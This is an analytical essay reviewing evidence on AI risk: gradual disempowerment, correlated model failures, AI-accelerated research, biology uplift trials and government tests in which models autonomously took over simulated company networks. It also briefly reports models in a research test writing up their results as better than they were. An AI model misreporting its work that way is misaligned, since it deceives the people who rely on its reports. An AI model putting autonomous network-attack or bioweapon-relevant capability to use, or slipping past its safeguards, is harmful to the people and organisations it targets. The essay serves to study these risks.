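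Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 Knight Institute essay that their view is closer to this position than to the idea of a sudden takeover. They note that Kasirzadeh still relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also think such harms are very serious but unlikely to be existential. Accumulative harm raises every hostile group's chance of success, because each has a weaker society to attack. Adoption therefore affects the total risk, even if very few people carry out the final attack.

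In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to catastrophe that needs no attacker and no power-seeking AI. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more importantly because none of these systems can run without people. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. States need taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats must keep some popular support.

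If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, states and companies will no longer depend on people to do it. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse. The economy might grow rapidly and look healthy while less and less of it served people. In the worst case, AI operations would outbid people for land and energy until basic necessities became unaffordable.

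Many people would presumably want to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition makes it hard to hold back. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to use AI. The fastest adopters again set the pace, this time through the market, and the cautious firms that Narayanan and Kapoor count on either follow or go out of business. Making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't solve the problem, because it could arise even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

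This argument depends more on capability than it first appears to. It requires AI to become better than people at nearly every kind of work, even if that happens slowly. As long as people remain better at many jobs, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect for at least 50 years, firms and states will still need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weak point. Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This is especially doubtful in Kasirzadeh's account, because a society close to collapse would struggle to provide the chip factories, steady electricity and investors that advanced AI needs.

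Reliance on a few similar models is a more immediate danger, and researchers can measure it. Goemans and colleagues mention two risks that nobody could discover by testing a single model. In a "monoculture", many organisations use the same model, so a subtle flaw in it affects them all at once. In a "cascading failure", mistakes by AI agents in connected systems, such as financial markets, set off further mistakes.

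*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions by trading in a simulated market. A crowd of people often forecasts better than its typical member because individual errors cancel out. But these ten agents all ran on the same model, and the market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent of a single agent. The agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), where *n* is the number of forecasters, the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

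Buying from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tested AI agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that the number of suppliers may overstate how diverse a system is. Real markets could dampen or amplify these effects, so the experiments don't show how large the danger is. But they suggest that adoption and capability can make each other's risks worse, because better models fail in more similar ways and wider use means that more depends on them when they fail.

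Shared blind spots are a problem for defending society with AI. If a hundred hospitals protect themselves with models that share a blind spot, an attacker who finds it can get into all of them.

### What the two sides affirmed together

The joint statement of November 2025 has eleven points. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Several points are forecasts. The others concern what people should do, and these show that the disagreement about safety was narrower than the essays had suggested.

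Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control, though the *AI 2027* writers repeated Alexander's reservation that control would not hold against superhuman AI.

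They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* writers added that handing over some important decisions might make sense later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe. Kulveit and colleagues would probably doubt that decision-makers would keep to this limit, since they argue that competition pushes them past it. The joint statement also calls the spread of AI through the economy generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it, but rejects "ramming AI into everything". This view is in tension with the fear that wide adoption is itself the danger, which none of the five signatories had made central to their case.

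They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and governments to protect whistleblowers. Auditing during training matters because it happens before anyone outside the company has adopted the system.

OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. The two sides still disagreed about whether this would bring an explosion of progress or stall for lack of real-world data, but both called rapid gains in secret potentially catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee the company or coordinate a response. They wanted the public to learn quickly about the latest capabilities, the rules that companies try to instil in their models, the methods of control and any safety incidents. They thought this openness would be worthwhile even if recursive self-improvement never happened.

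## How fast AI is taken up, in the economy and inside the AI companies

Both sides fear rapid gains in secret, which would require an AI company to adopt its own models much faster than everyone else does. Economists have measured adoption in the wider economy since soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2026 outsiders also got some figures from inside the companies, and these look very different from those for the wider economy.

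### The electric motor and the personal computer

Narayanan and Kapoor take their account of electrification from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. That share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Owners saved more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them redesign whole factories. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David found that the growth in motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of the increase.

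By some measures, generative AI has spread much faster than personal computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), found that about 40 percent of American adults used it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their Knight Institute essay that PCs were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that the comparison ignores how much people use each one.

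Bick, Blandin and Deming had measured that too. They estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all work hours.

### Why users and hours support opposite claims

Suppose one worker in four uses a chatbot for one hour of a forty-hour week. A quarter of the workforce has adopted AI, but AI assists only a quarter of one fortieth of all working time, or about 0.6 percent. If it makes each of those hours 25 percent more productive, the country's output rises by less than 0.2 percent. User counts are useful for estimating how many people a new feature could reach by tomorrow, but estimating how much work has changed requires counting hours.

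User counts have kept rising. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but a person who asks one question a week adds as much to that total as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

Revenue reflects some of the difference, because heavy users generally pay more. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year and makes up a larger share of the total each year. The newsletter *Second Thoughts* put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion in the spring of 2026, and called this extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for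 systems with such high test scores.

Sixty billion dollars is about a twentieth of one percent of world output, which makes AI look like a minor industry. If it grew eightfold a year for two more years, it would reach about 3 percent, far faster than any earlier technology did. Such growth may not last that long. Still, readers who focus on AI's current size will tend to side with Narayanan and Kapoor, and those who focus on its growth rate will tend to side with their critics.

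### What happens to output

Programming is the best place to look for effects on output, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and were 19 percent slower with it. For a later round, METR (2026) estimated speedups of 18 percent for one group of developers and 4 percent for another, both with wide margins of error, and warned readers not to rely on either. Many developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time developers reliably when they ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026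 than a year earlier. The refusals are also decent evidence of adoption, since people rarely turn down paid work to keep using a tool they don't find useful.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers on how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that developers in earlier research had overestimated their gains. After looking at some respondents' public work, METR thought the highest estimates were probably too high.

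Two studies from 2026 use records instead of opinions to measure AI's effect on software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the firm later reversed no larger a share of them than before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

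These results are consistent with each other because a tool that speeds up writing code leaves most of the other work unchanged. Someone still has to decide what a program should do, review the new code, test it with everything else and persuade people to use it. Factory owners who bought a motor but kept the old shafts were limited in the same way. The results are good evidence for the normal-technology account of the economy, and they come from software development, where one would most expect that account to fail.

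### Inside the companies that build AI

AI companies are unusually well placed to adopt AI, because their staff understand the tool, can use models that nobody else has, and spend much of their time programming. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, wrote that the vast majority of people he met at frontier laboratories and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI, and increasingly had it write the tests and check the code as well. Clark co-founded Anthropic and may be biased, but the company's records are consistent with his account. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

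How much the figure overstates the gain depends on how much of research is programming. In a summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone more than double an Anthropic researcher's output. As a simplified illustration, if code counts for a third of research and more code can partly stand in for the other two thirds, eight times as much code yields twice as much research (the cube root of eight).

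The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

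METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, meaning those with a clear goal. The public evidence for it is an index combining many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, possibly because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

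METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public,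 according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Investors might like to hear that progress is accelerating, but the company's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's interests favoured reporting faster or slower progress.

### How much faster the researchers must be

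Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated from the published figures that a twofold gain in overall progress implies a much larger gain for each researcher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the redacted version METR published.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and on how well its makers use that power. Better ideas improve only how well the power is used. Suppose that computing power and ideas normally add one unit of progress each per year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still adds one, ideas must add three, which is three times their usual amount. If ideas normally supplied two thirds of progress, they would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra allows for doubt about AI's share and uses a range of two to three.

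Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A common way to represent this, the Cobb–Douglas model, is

progress in ideas = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

if the two inputs matter equally. Labour alone must then grow fourfold to double progress, and ninefold to triple it. Cotra adds that easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up, and so arrives at roughly ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times. That is a long way from the 30 percent rise in software releases, but the two numbers measure opposite ends of the process. One is the help a researcher gets and the other is what comes out.

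Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas would buy more compute to test them. With slightly different weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast, and labour accounts for only a little over half of the speedup. Tadepalli's full estimate puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. METR did not rule this out, because it excluded only faster growth in training compute, and Tadepalli is referring to compute for experiments.

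The objection seems right about the arithmetic, but AI would still have caused the acceleration, in the ordinary sense, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster. The objection does change the forecast, because on Tadepalli's account the company needs ever more chips to sustain the acceleration, and it can't make them itself.

### What the models can't yet do alone

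METR measured people working with AI. Other researchers have tested whether models can do AI research without people, and the results are much weaker.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Researchers had published that method recently enough that some of the models had never seen it. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Among those that hadn't seen the method, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models that already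 knew of the method did better but still didn't fully match it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less structured test that Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues ran in July 2026. They took the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answer, and gave it to AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars. The teams behind the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

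The researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. AI reviewers warned them about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

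Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this argument, and they brought in collaborators who don't all share their views. Despite these weaknesses, Epoch AI got a similar result with a different design, and so did METR in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made 82 improvements for a total speedup of 33 times, and each further one percent took about 16 hours of work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 to improve on the record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

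This is all consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic. A model with poor judgement can still make a researcher with good judgement much faster, because the researcher chooses the question and notices when an approach has failed. The tests also used models available to outsiders, so they are less informative about what a company can do with unreleased models and far more computing power.

### Whether the loop could outrun the rest of the economy

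AI companies have so far depended on adoption. Customers supply revenue, which pays for chips, and their complaints show where a product fails. Recursive self-improvement, in which models do most of the work of producing better models, would weaken this dependence. A company could then develop several generations of models while hospitals and banks were still deciding whether to buy the first. Researchers could infer very little about adoption from capability, or about capability from surveys of firms. The company would still need money, but investors can supply that before customers do.

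Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as they did in their 2025 guide, that the obstacles to progress lie outside the AI. In their July 2026 article, they name computing power and data from real-world experiments, and add that some obstacles go unnoticed until progress runs into them. For example, few people foresaw how much energy infrastructure data centres would need.

They rely on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can speed up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose AI can do half of the work of research, and people or slow experiments must do the other half. Research can then never go more than twice as fast, however fast AI's half becomes. The Cobb–Douglas model has no such limit, because more of one input can always make up for less of the other. The difference between the two becomes very large as AI improves, as this invented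 example with equal halves shows.

| Speedup in the part AI can do | Whole process, Amdahl's law | Whole process, Cobb–Douglas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |

The two models are hard to tell apart at the start, where most of the data come from. METR's result helps a little. If Cotra is right that ideas are arriving 2.5 times as fast, the part of the work that AI can't speed up must be less than 40 percent, because a share of 40 percent or more would keep the speedup below 2.5 times. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly thinks the report rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he has seen economists make, but that a shortage of computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he had thought,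 but is only moderately more confident that progress would then explode.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the evidence more pessimistically. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have the least evidence on the point where they most need it.

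### The 2025 forecasts so far

The joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025 included several forecasts on which both sides agreed, and one of them has since proved wrong. The signatories expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in theoretical computer science, with no human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results, and OpenAI's AI also refuted it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the early work, so the 3-SAT result is better evidence that AI can discover new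 science independently.

The forecast has already failed in mathematics, more than two years early. The signatories may well have had laboratories in mind, and AI has not shown the same independence in fields that depend on slow experiments. But few people in 2025 would have read the sentence as excluding mathematics from science. Both sides made this error, though Daniel Kokotajlo and the other *AI 2027* writers had accepted the forecast "only barely", which is a small point in their favour.

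What this means for the dispute depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks it does, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. One difficulty with the comparison is that a computer can check a proof, but not all AI research can be checked this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically reward a model for a right answer. Much AI research is also easy to check, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. The choice of which question to pursue is not easy to check, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong in making it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that progress will be quick on the checkable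 parts, but doubt that this will lead to an explosion.

A second joint forecast is coming true early. The signatories thought AI might match human experts on the leading benchmarks, or standard tests, by 2027 or 2028. By May 2026 Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, which Clark considered close to the highest meaningful score. Narayanan and Kapoor had added that high scores would not translate easily into useful work, and they have been right so far. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored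 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the real tasks.

The signatories also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", because something else would hold progress back. The meaning of "dramatically" is now in dispute. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If AI deserves less than half of the credit, as Tadepalli argues, the joint forecast may still hold for now, but only narrowly.

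The *AI 2027* writers graded their own forecasts in early 2026 and found that, overall, the world had moved at about 65 percent of the pace in their story. The worst score, 17 percent, was for the speedup that AI gives to AI research. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so it had started lower but risen about as steeply as they expected. AI company revenue has since passed their forecast.

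Their dates have moved both ways. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and 2030 by that November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that after METR's report, Kokotajlo's baseline became an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks some people have updated too much, and warns readers to also prepare for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. Moving a forecast two years later and then three years earlier within eighteen months may be a sensible response to evidence, but the dates deserve little weight.

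The evidence so far is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast that large economic effects will take decades, but it could hardly have contradicted the forecast this early. They have been less accurate about the speed of AI research, which they say matters less to their case.

### What adoption data cannot show about catastrophe

A survey of firms counts Anthropic as one firm, however much it uses AI. Surveys also record whether people use AI but seldom what they let it do unsupervised, so a thousand companies that use it to summarise meetings outweigh one that lets agents change the software it depends on. Surveys also miss attackers' use of AI.

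The surveys also can't give much warning, because they cover products that companies have already released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models. Measurement is getting harder even for those with access to such models, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

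The speed of adoption is therefore a poor guide to how likely catastrophe is. Anthropic is the best example of fast adoption without high risk. Its staff had adopted AI about as fully as any workforce in the world when METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

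## Controlled tests of what AI adds to an attacker

Surveys of firms can't show what an attacker could do with AI, so researchers test it directly. An uplift trial compares how well people with AI and people without it do a task, while a capability test gives the task to the model alone.

### How the tests work

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before. To measure it, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets AI and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet, because a would-be attacker without AI could still use Google and YouTube. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had AI. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference in success is probably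 due to AI.

Researchers often express the difference as a ratio. If 20 percent of people succeed with AI and 10 percent succeed without it, the ratio is 2. They also give a 95 percent interval, which is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. If the range includes 1, AI may have made no difference.

In a capability test, researchers give a model a task and some tools and record whether it finishes, without a human comparison. A high score doesn't prove uplift, because ordinary tools might have been enough, or a novice might not know how to get the same performance out of the model. But controlled trials are slow. Participants in the largest public trial in biology finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, when newer models were already on sale. A capability test can take days and can cover a model that the public has never used.

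### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI was outperforming specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post by one of the researchers who then tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the lab.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without a teacher for four hours a day over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence,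 using a harmless virus common in laboratories. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the sequence.

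That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A very large uplift is unlikely given these results, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

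Other measures in the trial did favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 17. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. I would not dismiss it, though, because the separate measures also favour AI.

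Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

### Whether the barrier is physical

A common reason for doubting that chatbots will lead to bioterrorism is that the main obstacles are materials, equipment and hands-on skill, none of which a chatbot can supply. The trial did not test the first two obstacles, because the researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and let them choose supplies from a list. Participants also did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. A real attacker would have to buy everything without alarming a supplier, and Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against biological weapons at this stage. If that barrier holds, a chatbot would help a real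 attacker less than it helped the participants.

The evidence on skill is mixed. About 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks even with everything in front of them. But more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had expected to be especially hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Far fewer people than expected assembled the DNA. For that task, the models often gave people wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, so participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors of this kind. Some of the barrier in 2025 was therefore a weakness of the models that may not last.

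Trained biologists may also be a greater worry than novices. They can tell when a model's answer is wrong and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI has helped professional researchers more. There are fewer trained biologists than curious amateurs, but a hostile biologist would start with most of the skills that the participants lacked, and a trial of novices can't show how much AI would help such a person.

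### Novices at a screen

The results are very different when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting as much from AI as they could have. Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little trouble obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

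The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, but the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Some participants already had experience testing AI models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison.

Even so, study design alone doesn't easily explain the gap between the two studies. The bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the laboratory trial's, 2.62, although people in both studies used largely the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one measures accuracy and the other measures completion. But the most natural explanation is that AI helped much more with answering questions than with handling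 cells.

It is also unclear how much a given uplift would matter outside the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubled chance that people cause a disease outbreak. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is well below fivefold. The link to outbreaks is a judgement, though, and forecasters had expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than it did, predicting success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

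Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old. Participants in the laboratory got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and that warning applies even more in December 2026 than when they wrote it.

### Simulated company networks

Hacking tests have kept up with new models better, because most are capability tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. Its hardest cyber tests use "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over.

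One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

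AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than earlier ranges, which contained a deliberate weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had no such path and followed many of the practices that security professionals recommend. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took over the range without human help.

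| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

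An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

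Small differences in the table, such as the improvement from three successes to six, could easily be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck.

### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are closer to what the developer's staff, a thief who stole the model, or a customer who bypassed the safeguards could do. They don't show what a customer could do with the public version while its safeguards are in place.

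Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team might notice an intruder in 15 hours. AISI had noted the same limitation in its earlier ranges, where a model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This limitation matters much more for a large bank than for a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night.

A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists among the reasons for caution. It is hard to judge from outside how much the extra access helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, the error can't explain why that model failed and its successors didn't, but the successors might still have done worse on the network AISI meant to build.

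Zero Energy is also a single network. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all twelve runs, which is good evidence that it can do so reliably. The result is much weaker evidence of how the model would do against twelve different companies, because each network would have its own strengths and weaknesses.

OpenAI classifies both models as "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its results support that classification. OpenAI applies the label to a model that can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are reasonable evidence of the second ability, but a test on a simulated company can't establish the first.

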